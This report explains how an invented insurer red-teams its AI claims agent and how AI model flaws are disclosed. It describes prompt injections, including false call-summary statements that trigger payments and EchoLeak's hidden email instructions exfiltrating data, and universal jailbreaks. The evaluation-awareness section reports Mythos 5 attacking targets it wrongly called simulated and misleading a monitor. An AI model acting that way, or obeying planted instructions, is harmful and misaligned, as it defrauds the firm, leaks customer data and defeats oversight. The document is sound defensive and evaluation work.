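The regression set runs first. It takes half a day, most of it spent looking into anything that has changed. It shows whether earlier fixes still hold, but it is poor evidence of how the agent would cope with a determined attacker.

Suppose a fixed test set holds 200 attacks, 20 of which succeeded in the spring. The engineers add a filter that recognises the wording of those 20, and in the autumn none of the 200 works. The measured success rate has fallen from 10% to zero, but if new attacks of the same kind still work one time in ten, customers are no safer than before. A fixed set overstates safety because the defenders have already seen its attacks and because real attackers can try something else after a refusal.

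An attack that adjusts to the defence in this way is called adaptive. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The 2025 public competition, which offered prize money for making agents break their rules, supports this finding. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gives figures that appear to come from the competition: 1.8 million attempts against 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model was vulnerable, although only about one attempt in 29 succeeded.

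Later reports suggest that defences have improved but can still be bypassed. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* covers AISI's findings of December 2025. Across several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, though they could bypass every system's safeguards in some way. In 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. These times come from specialists attacking a model's safeguards, so they do not show how long an insurance fraudster would need. The insurer's testers still use the same measure, recording how long they worked before each first success. If that time grows from one quarter to the next for testers of similar skill, the agent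 is probably getting harder to attack, even if they always succeed eventually.

A team can generate new attacks with software, often another LLM that writes and sends variations, or have people devise them. Software is cheap, can run without breaks and can repeat an attack exactly. People understand the business, so a tester who has handled claims knows which kind of garage invoice staff never question, which an attacking model may miss. AISI's testers use both methods. According to The Indian Express, they asked a chatbot for dangerous information by hand and, when it refused, used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts.

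*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) provides some evidence for combining people with AI. In the hardest of the three hacking challenges it analyses, a team of people working with AI got much further than any team of AI alone. A team that gave its AI only the original task description did no better than the automated teams, which suggests that the advantage came from what the people knew. The comparison isn't clean, though, because technical restrictions, such as a lack of administrator rights, also held the automated teams back.

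At the insurer, the testers choose the approach and use software to produce variations of it. They spend four of the six days on email and call summaries, which the spring evaluation did not cover, and the other two on whatever looks promising once they know the system better.

### Grading

The testers grade each attempt against the definition of success that they wrote before the test. Otherwise they might see a strange but harmless reply and decide afterwards what it shows. Where possible, they grade the effect of the attempt and ignore what the agent says. An agent may write that it has declined a claim and still approve the payment, so they check the test ledger for the payment.

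Letters are harder to grade because a person or a model has to read them. A person is more reliable at spotting a subtle leak of another customer's details but can't read thousands of transcripts in a day and a half. A model can, but it can be misled by the reasoning it reads, as the monitor was by Mythos 5's. AISI's free tool, Transect, helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript.

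The insurer uses software to check the ledger and a model to sort the letters. A person then reads every apparent success and a random sample of the apparent failures. If the sample turns up a missed success, they read more of the apparent failures. Attempts that ended because the test copy crashed or timed out count as neither successes nor failures, and the testers run them again.

### When the model recognises a test

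A model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Testers worry that it will behave better than it would in real use. If the claims agent refuses a doctored invoice because the claimant is called Test User 7, the tester learns little about how it would handle one from a real customer.

The 2026 incidents raised the opposite worry, that a model might do more harm if it thinks nothing is real. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation. It later withdrew that account and said it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they said. It now describes the reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let the model continue its task.

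Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulation and reached a similar view in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

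Neither good nor bad behaviour in a simulated test is conclusive evidence of how a model will behave in real use. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models did harm less often, and when they did, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. It was, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

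The insurer therefore counts a failure in full, but gives a pass less weight if the agent showed signs of recognising the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly points out that success in a capability test sets a lower bound on what a system can do. In the same way, one fraudulent payment proves that the claims agent can be fooled, but an agent that has refused a hundred fraudulent claims might still be fooled by another.

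The testers can make the agent less likely to recognise a test by basing the test claims on real ones, replacing the customers' details but leaving in the usual spelling mistakes and missing pages. They can also submit the same attacks twice, once in realistic claims and once in claims that are obviously tests. If the agent is much more careful with the obvious ones, the testers should also distrust its results on the other tests it passed. Treating both alike is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised the realistic claims as well.

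A limit that the payment software enforces, such as the £200 limit, largely avoids the problem because it applies regardless of how the agent interprets its surroundings.

### The report, the repairs and the retest

The final report has to let the head of claims decide whether the agent can stay in service, and let an engineer reproduce each failure. The insurer's version opens with one page that gives the system, its version, the testers, the dates and the decision they want. The remaining parts are:

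- the scope, including what the testers left out and why;
- results for each of the five goals, with attempts and successes, and old and new attacks shown separately;
- differences between the test copy and the live system, and any signs that the agent recognised the test;
- the containment checks, and anything that got past them;
- one entry for each finding.

The text of the attacks goes into an annex that only the testers and engineers can open, because a fraudster could use it. The entry for the autumn's most serious finding looks like this.

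| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A caller can get the agent to approve a payment by making false statements that the call summary repeats |
| Attack goal | Plant false facts that affect a later decision |
| Result | 6 successes in 40 attempts, the largest for £180 |
| First success | After three hours of work |
| Likely cause | The agent treats a call summary as a record of facts that staff have checked |
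| Severity | High, provisional |
| Restriction until the repair | A person approves every payment on a claim that contains a call summary |
| Owner and deadline | Head of claims, week nine |

The engineers first propose adding a sentence to the system prompt that tells the agent not to trust call summaries. This would take ten minutes and probably stop most of the 40 attempts, but the model would still make the decision and may not follow the sentence every time. They could instead change the payment software to reject an approval unless the claim file contains a document that a staff member has checked. That would take three weeks and slow down some honest claims. The head of claims decides to do both, adding the sentence immediately and keeping the restriction in place until the software is ready.

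The retest in week ten starts with the original attack, repeated enough times that a lower success rate is unlikely to be luck. Testing only this attack would repeat the mistake of the fixed set, because the engineers designed the repair with it in mind. A tester who knows how the repair works therefore also tries to get round it. The original tester can repeat the attack fastest, but a colleague with no favourite approach may be better at getting round the repair. Finally, the testers submit 50 ordinary claims that include phone calls, because an agent that no longer pays anyone would also pass the security test.

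If the repair holds, the original attack and the best of the variations join the regression set, and the head of claims lifts the restriction. If it doesn't, the restriction stays and the finding goes to the review meeting in week twelve.

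## Reading the results: success rates, sample sizes and retests

In the autumn evaluation, a caller's false statements led the claims agent to approve a payment in 6 of 40 attempts. That is an attack success rate of 15%. An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve a stated harmful result under stated conditions, and the percentage means little without the conditions. The invented insurer gives these with every rate:

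- the attack set, including whether the engineers had seen the attacks before;
- the number of attempts per goal, and whether the percentage counts attempts or goals;
- the version of the model and of the application around it;
- the settings, such as the system prompt, tools, filters and temperature (how much randomness the model uses when it picks words);
- the grader, meaning the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and the definition it applies.

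Many published success rates measure the share of attack goals achieved, counting a goal as achieved if any of several attempts succeeds, so the rate rises with the number of attempts. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate across five prompt injection tasks was 57% with one attempt at each and 80% with 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, so NIST also recommends looking at the rate for each task.

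The environment a model works in can matter even more. According to VentureBeat, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The choice of grader can reverse a result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreak methods on three small models. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when it judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that in 31 the model had just translated the request back into English.

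### Rates that cannot be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately. One of their examples is an earlier paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival method. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, while the rival method got one response per request. Even if each response has only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

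Different attack sets can also rank the same models differently. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic in which Sol was the most robust of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, though attackers still succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that Sol was the least robust of the three on OpenAI's own set of indirect attacks, at 3.77% against 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Both rankings can be correct, because a model may resist one set of attacks well and another badly.

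A deployer therefore can't choose a model by comparing vendors' published rates. VentureBeat compared vendors' safety documents and found that Anthropic gave results for four kinds of use, OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, and Google published no results for prompt injection. To compare two models, the insurer has to run the same attacks on both inside its own application, with the same number of attempts and a grader it has checked on both.

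### What a clean result rules out

Suppose testers make 20 attempts to get another customer's details and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 14%, all 20 attempts would still fail about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 14%. Twenty attempts are enough to catch a glaring weakness, but they are weak evidence that an agent handling thousands of claims is safe to release.

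The same calculation gives the number of attempts, all unsuccessful, that it takes to rule out other rates.

| To show that the true rate is below | Attempts needed with no success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the upper limit on the true success rate, at 95% confidence. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of similar scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3%.

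When some attempts succeed, the testers need a range for the success rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreak tests, uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works even when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. For 6 successes in 40 attempts, the range is 7% to 29%. The head of claims should plan for the upper end until the testers have made more attempts.

These bounds account only for chance, and apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. By the arithmetic above, 6,000 failed attacks would put the success rate below 0.05%. But Willison (2026), writing about 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts, warns that they don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

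### Repeated attempts

If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The insurer therefore has to consider how many attempts a fraudster can make as well as how often each one works. If it froze a claim for review after five suspicious documents, the chance of success on that claim would fall to about 5%, although the fraudster could open other claims.

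The 63% depends on every attempt having the same 1% chance, whatever happened before. That assumption often fails.

Some goals are harder than others. If half of the insurer's test claims were impossible to exploit and attacks on the other half succeeded 2% of the time, the average success rate would still be 1%. But 100 attempts on each claim would succeed on only 43% of the claims. Real figures show a similar gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

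Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how an attack's chance of success varies across requests in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. A company can only make such an estimate if it records the results for each request separately.

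Attackers also learn from refusals, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts a whole adaptive attack with a fixed budget as one trial. By that rule, an insurer's tester who refines one approach over 60 messages has run one trial, though the test report should also give the number of messages.

A third problem is that testing five ideas with 20 rewordings each gives much less information than testing a hundred different ideas. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permitted limits, handles this by calculating its confidence intervals from whole tasks instead of single runs. The insurer should group attempts by idea. If 299 rewordings of one idea all fail, the testers have good evidence about that idea but little about any other.

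### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a grader catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures, which sounds good. In 10,000 attempts with a true success rate of 1%, it produces these results:

| | Flagged as a success | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real failures | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The grader's results give a success rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and only about a third of the attacks it flags as successful actually worked. If the insurer acted on the raw figure, it might hold back a sound release or have engineers investigate 198 attacks that failed.

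Grading errors also build up when a goal needs only one successful attempt. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader that mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes, with each error independent, would mark 39.5% of goals as met after 50 attempts each, even if every attempt had failed.

Real graders can be much worse than the one in the table. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with more than 6,000 human labels and found that, on average, the graders did only slightly better than chance on the output of attacked models. People labelled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged, so the study is better evidence about false flags than about missed successes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes, such as to the style of a model's answer, could increase the share of harmful answers that a grader missed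 by up to 24 percentage points.

If the grader's error rates are known, a formula can correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a version that amounts to this:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the grader above, the corrected rate is (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 1%. But a company has to estimate the grader's error rates from examples that people have labelled, which makes the corrected rate uncertain. If the grader wrongly flags 4 of 200 attacks known to have failed, its false-flag rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%. At 5%, false flags alone could account for the entire 2.9%. When attacks rarely succeed, most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the false-flag rate, so most of the human labelling should go towards estimating it.

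ScopeBench uses its corrected figure as a secondary check. Its main results are a minimum, based on violations that software could verify directly, and an estimate that adds those flagged by the grader. The insurer can likewise report payments in the test ledger separately from leaks in letters.

The insurer requires a person to read every flagged letter, which removes the 198 false flags and leaves a confirmed rate of 0.9%, close to the true rate. Finding the ten missed successes is harder, because a random sample of 200 unflagged letters has less than a one-in-five chance of including any of them. The testers can measure the catch rate with less work by adding letters with known leaks to the pile and counting how many the grader flags.

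### Comparing one quarter with the next

Suppose 6 of 100 attempts succeeded last quarter and 3 of 100 succeeded this quarter. The observed success rate halved, but if the agent had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than three times in ten. The results are consistent with anything from a fall of about nine percentage points in the underlying success rate to a rise of about three. The insurer should record that it has not established a change, and should not lift a restriction because of these results.

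With 400 attempts in each quarter and the same percentages, the evidence for a fall is borderline. The probability that chance alone would produce such a gap is 4% by a standard test and 6% by a more cautious version, and the usual limit is 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 6% to 3%, the testers would need about 750 attempts each quarter, and more if many of them are near-copies.

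The grader can also create a false trend. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of error on the two systems' outputs. The insurer's testers therefore need to recheck the grader on the new model's letters after an update.

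A chart of results should plot the regression set and new attacks as separate lines. These invented results show what happens if the insurer combines the two. The brackets give 95% ranges.

| | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Regression set | 4 of 200, 2% (0.8–5%) | 4 of 400, 1% (0.4–2.5%) |
| New attacks | 12 of 100, 12% (7–20%) | 15 of 100, 15% (9–23%) |
| Combined | 16 of 300, 5.3% | 19 of 500, 3.8% |

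The new attacks did slightly better than before, but the combined rate falls, mainly because the regression set, whose attacks rarely work, has doubled in size. An average would also have hidden the gap in NIST's tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest attack that testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

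The regression line should include only attacks that the testers ran in both quarters, and the chart should mark any that failed before and now succeed. Even one of these deserves investigation, regardless of the average. The line for new attacks should have a note saying how many people worked on them and for how many hours, because it also rises when the testers get better.

To find out whether the agent itself has changed, the testers can also run this quarter's new attacks on last quarter's version, if the vendor still offers it. This is the fairest comparison available because the attacks, testers and grader are the same for both versions. However, attacks developed against the new version may work better on it than on the old one.

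### Closing a finding

A finding stays open until someone other than the engineer who made the repair has checked it. The insurer's rules are:

1. Test the exact version that will go live, with the original settings and definition of success.
2. Write down the number of attempts before starting, and do not restart the count after a success.
3. Use the original attack and variants of it, including some by a tester who knows how the repair works.
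4. Check that normal use still works.
5. Keep the finding open if any attempt succeeds.
6. Record the evidence, add the attacks to the regression set, and reopen the finding if one of them works later.

The second rule prevents testers from repeating a short test until it happens to pass. The number of attempts depends on the success rate the insurer wants to rule out. The call-summary attack worked 15% of the time before the repair, so 20 failed attempts in a row would be good evidence that the repair had some effect. But if the repair had only reduced the rate to 3%, there would still be a more than 50% chance that all 20 attempts would fail.

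The insurer therefore makes 300 attempts, 60 with the original attack and 20 with each of 12 variants. If none succeeds, the rate for this mixture is below 1%. With only 20 attempts per variant, the rate for any single variant could still be 14%, and a fraudster might use that one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) found that success rates vary substantially between versions of the same attack, and argues that testers should report the spread. The insurer's testers also give extra attempts to any variant that comes close to succeeding, for example by getting the agent to draft an approval that it then withdraws.

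These numbers apply to repairs that depend on the model's judgement, such as the sentence in the system prompt. The new rule in the payment software always gives the same answer to the same input, so the testers would learn almost nothing from repeating one attack 300 times. They instead check every route to a payment, including split payments and claims with missing documents.

Even if the agent correctly handles all 50 ordinary claims in the retest, it could be wrongly refusing up to 6% of such claims, so the insurer also watches the refusal rate for a month after release. Some of the test claims should be genuine but contain an attack. The agent should ignore the attack and pay what the insurer owes. Cortex calls this outcome secure and useful, and describes measuring it in live tests as a goal that its own system cannot yet meet.

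### Pass thresholds and remaining risk

A pass threshold is the highest attack success rate at which a system may go live. Each company has to set its own, and there is little guidance on reading test results. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), for example, excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results. Vendors' best figures are not a safe threshold either. Anthropic reports a 1.4% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards, against an attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% rate as a meaningful risk.

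The insurer sets a threshold for each attack goal before testing begins.

| Attack goal | Threshold | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Get a payment that the claim does not justify | Below 1% | 299 attempts with no success, or a larger test whose upper bound is below 1% |
| Get more than £200 without a person's consent | No success by any route | A check of every route through the payment software |
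| Obtain another customer's details | No success | 299 attempts, and a check of the access rules |
| Plant false facts that affect a later decision | Below 1% | As for the first goal |
| Learn the rules for automatic approval | Below 10% | 29 attempts with no success |

The last threshold is loose because honest customers can work out much of the approval policy from their own claims, and the payment controls should work even if everyone knows the policy. All the percentages apply to the upper bound on the success rate. Two successes in 400 attempts is a rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could be above 1.5%, so the agent would fail a 1% threshold.

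Estimating the cost of successful attacks can help to set a threshold, but the estimate can easily be too low. At £180 per payment, 1,000 fraudulent attempts a year with a 1% success rate would cost the insurer £1,800. But fraudsters who find a method that works will repeat it and may share it, which will push their success rate far above 1%. The limit on total payments before a person steps in is a better guide to the worst case. It also matters whether the insurer can undo the damage, since it may recover a wrong payment but can't take back a customer's medical details. Willison advises against deploying a system where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

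The person who accepts a remaining risk should be responsible for any loss and able to pay for the alternative. That excludes the test lead, whose job is to state the risk accurately, and the engineers, who would be judging their own fix. At the insurer, the head of claims and the head of security can together accept a risk within the threshold. The chief operating officer decides on risks above it, as with any other exception. If customers would bear the risk, the lawyer first checks whether the company may accept it.

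The written acceptance lists the measured rate and its upper bound, the largest plausible loss, the restrictions that remain in place and an end date. It expires on that date, or earlier if a trigger occurs. If nobody renews it, the claims agent again needs a person's approval for every affected payment.

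## How disclosing a model flaw differs from disclosing a software bug

A company's own tests will miss some flaws, and researchers and customers will report some of these. Software companies handle such reports through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps the flaw private for an agreed period, the embargo, while the company works on a repair. The company normally offers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith within its rules. When the embargo ends, the finder may publish, even if the repair is not ready. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes this arrangement as a compromise that researchers and vendors reached only after a long struggle.

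The bargain works well under these conditions:

- both sides agree that the behaviour is a defect;
- one organisation owns the defective part and can change it;
- the company can reproduce the problem from the report;
- engineers can write a patch, which gives the embargo a natural end;
- publication helps defenders more than attackers once the patch is out;
- the flaw has an identifier, usually from CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, so that everyone affected knows which flaw the others mean.

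Some flaws in AI systems meet all of these conditions, and others meet almost none.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, it could follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. The security company Aim Security found the flaw and privately told Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711.

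EchoLeak was a prompt injection, a type of weakness with no complete fix, but the usual process of private report, repair and publication still worked. Copilot was clearly not meant to send a company's data to outsiders. Microsoft ran the product, so it could block the route by which the data left without waiting for a model that never obeys hidden text. Publishing the details afterwards gave attackers little, because they had no unrepaired copy of the service to attack.

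The invented insurer's June report was about the assistant showing details from another customer's claim. It was just as easy to handle, because the insurer owned the faulty access rule and could correct it.

### A universal jailbreak

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research programme, reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI. He sent screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, excludes "model issues" and directs them to a safety email address. He used that address and, by his account, received only an automated reply.

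That is one researcher's experience with one company, and SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without telling him. But a universal jailbreak would make the bargain harder to keep even at a company that answered promptly.

**The defect.** Someone who jailbreaks a model does so in their own conversation, without breaking into an account or stealing a file, and the model produces text, as intended. Most people would agree that instructions for a chemical weapon are a failure, but they might disagree about a violent short story.

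It can also be unclear whether a single bad answer shows a defect. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* gives the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to make mistakes. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, but an easy way to get any email past it is well worth reporting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that vulnerabilities in machine learning are often harder to identify precisely than software bugs but can be easy to exploit.

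A vendor's engineer who tries to reproduce a jailbreak only a few times may get nothing but refusals and close the report. Finders can reduce this risk by stating how many attempts they made and how many worked. A harder problem is that the model may have changed since the finder tested it. Users of an online model often can't see which version they have, and once the vendor has changed it, nobody outside the company can check the original claim.

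A model flaw may have more than one owner, because a jailbreak found on one vendor's model may also work on another's. Each vendor can change only its own model, and the first to publish its fix may alert attackers to the models that are still vulnerable.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the impact. By that standard, most repairs to a model are mitigations. If retraining cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 40% to 2%, the vendor has made real progress, but someone who keeps trying will probably still succeed. The parties to the disclosure therefore have to agree to end the embargo once the success rate is low enough, or on a set date, rather than simply on the day of the patch.

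Even a good repair may not reach every copy of a model. Some vendors release a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) so that anyone can download and run it. They can publish a safer version later, but they can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

After a software company patches a bug, publishing the technical details helps other engineers check their own systems and avoid the same mistake. The details of a jailbreak can include the model's answers, and if one of those is a recipe for a weapon, publishing it is just as dangerous after the vendor has repaired the model.

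### Gaps in the CVE catalogue

A company can easily overlook a flaw that has no CVE number. Spring and colleagues explain that commercial scanning tools identify the software on a computer and look up its CVE entries, and that US government rules about patching "known" vulnerabilities apply in practice to those with a CVE number. If the insurer's security team relies on such tools, it will probably hear about a bug in a code library used by the claims agent but is unlikely to hear about a jailbreak of the model.

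Few entries in the CVE catalogue involve adversarial attacks on AI. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 2,000 of them (1.57%) concerned AI. Two-thirds of those were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and the rest, about 670 entries or 0.52% of the total, involved adversarial attacks on AI. That last count is uncertain because such entries are so rare. If the agents wrongly flagged one unrelated entry in 200, those errors would account for about 640 of the 670.

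The CVE programme's rules leave a lot of discretion over what gets a CVE number. The 2020 version that Spring and colleagues quote does not strictly define a vulnerability. The programme must treat something as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, but if a report only describes a negative impact, the organisation assigning numbers can decide whether to treat it as one.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* gives examples of the uneven results. A method for copying the email security company Proofpoint's model received a CVE number, although exploiting it takes a lot of data. A method for evading Cylance's malware detector received no CVE number, but it did receive a public note from the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that coordinates fixes between people who find flaws and vendors.

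The low count reflects which flaws people report through this route and which ones vendors are willing to call vulnerabilities, so it is a poor measure of how many flaws AI models have.

### What 264 AI vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study for USENIX Security 2026, provides the best evidence on vendors' willingness to accept reports of AI vulnerabilities. The researchers identified 264 vendors from lists of AI products in nine categories by the market research company Gartner. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on bug bounty platforms, through search engines, on the vendor's website and in the standard website file for vulnerability reporting instructions. They found 168 policies and analysed the 48 that mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

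A review of 264 vendors found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Another 40% paid for reports, about 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 18% of all the vendors mentioned AI risks, compared with 48% of those that supply models.

The researchers then counted how often the policies put each type of AI vulnerability in or out of scope.

| Type of vulnerability | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
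|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on few policies. If one more of the 11 vendors that mention jailbreaks had accepted them, the share would be 36% instead of 27%. The policies also date from August 2025 or earlier, and several vendors have changed theirs since.

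The order of the rows is more informative than the exact figures. Vendors readily accept reports of a broken security boundary, such as one customer reading another's data. Some accept prompt injection only when it breaks such a boundary, and one policy requires that the model's output change a victim's account or data. Piao and colleagues think vendors readily accept reports of model extraction because their own intellectual property is at stake. Vendors may accept reports of jailbreaks and hallucinations less readily partly because these mostly harm other people, though they are also harder to define and repair.

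A policy that doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still cover them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had a policy that didn't mention them, but the company had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The study also doesn't describe deployers like the insurer, because it left out companies that only put an AI chatbot on their website.

Vendors that do pay for AI vulnerability reports mostly pay the same as for other reports. Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 paid the same as for ordinary ones, nine paid more than for most ordinary vulnerabilities of comparable severity, and four paid less.

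### Should a bug bounty cover jailbreaks?

Google's policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully mitigating it "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google has also argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. OpenAI has likewise argued that model security issues are a poor fit for bug bounties because they are not separate vulnerabilities that engineers can fix directly.

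There is a practical case for this position. A vendor that runs a bounty programme promises to assess each report, pay for the valid ones and close them. If thousands of wordings exploit the same weakness, the vendor could pay for each one and learn very little from most of them. Google doesn't refuse AI reports in general. Piao and colleagues count it among the nine vendors that support such reports most actively, partly because it has a separate reporting channel for abuse risks.

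Google's argument about the user's own session is the weaker of its two. It works when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but if a chatbot helps someone make a chemical weapon, the weapon would injure people outside that session.

The argument about infeasibility is stronger, but it shows only that a vendor can't promise a complete fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks, so one good report may be very useful. AISI also found that its testers needed hours to do what had once taken minutes. This suggests that safeguards can improve without becoming complete, though it doesn't show how much outside reports contributed.

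Google prefers that people use the reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. They could label an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down button, but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't track the report. There was also a form for legal complaints, with a notice that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Neither tool let them describe the method that produced the answer, which an engineer would need.

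In *From bugs to bypasses*, the AI Security Institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examine how far vulnerability disclosure can help with safeguard bypasses, which include jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they broadly welcome bounty programmes for bypasses, but warn that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They advise developers to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before opening the programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

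Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* also recommends that developers have mature security management and disclosure processes before inviting people to report bypasses, because they might otherwise mishandle the reports. This is good advice for a deployer too. If the insurer can't yet deal reliably with a report about its login page, inviting jailbreak reports will only add to its backlog.

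Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through a dedicated safety channel, though they don't say these problems belong in bug bounties. Tracking them seems the minimum, since a vendor that refuses to pay for jailbreaks can still read the reports.

### Non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, including those that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher must first be accepted into the company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

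The reason for secrecy is obvious. If a finder publishes a working jailbreak before the vendor has repaired the model, other people can use it to get the same dangerous answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and they agree that an NDA should cover full prompts and harmful outputs. They object to agreements that go further and have no end date, for these reasons:

- The finder may not be free to warn a second vendor whose model has the same weakness.
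- Governments and the public can't see how often safeguards fail or how quickly vendors respond.
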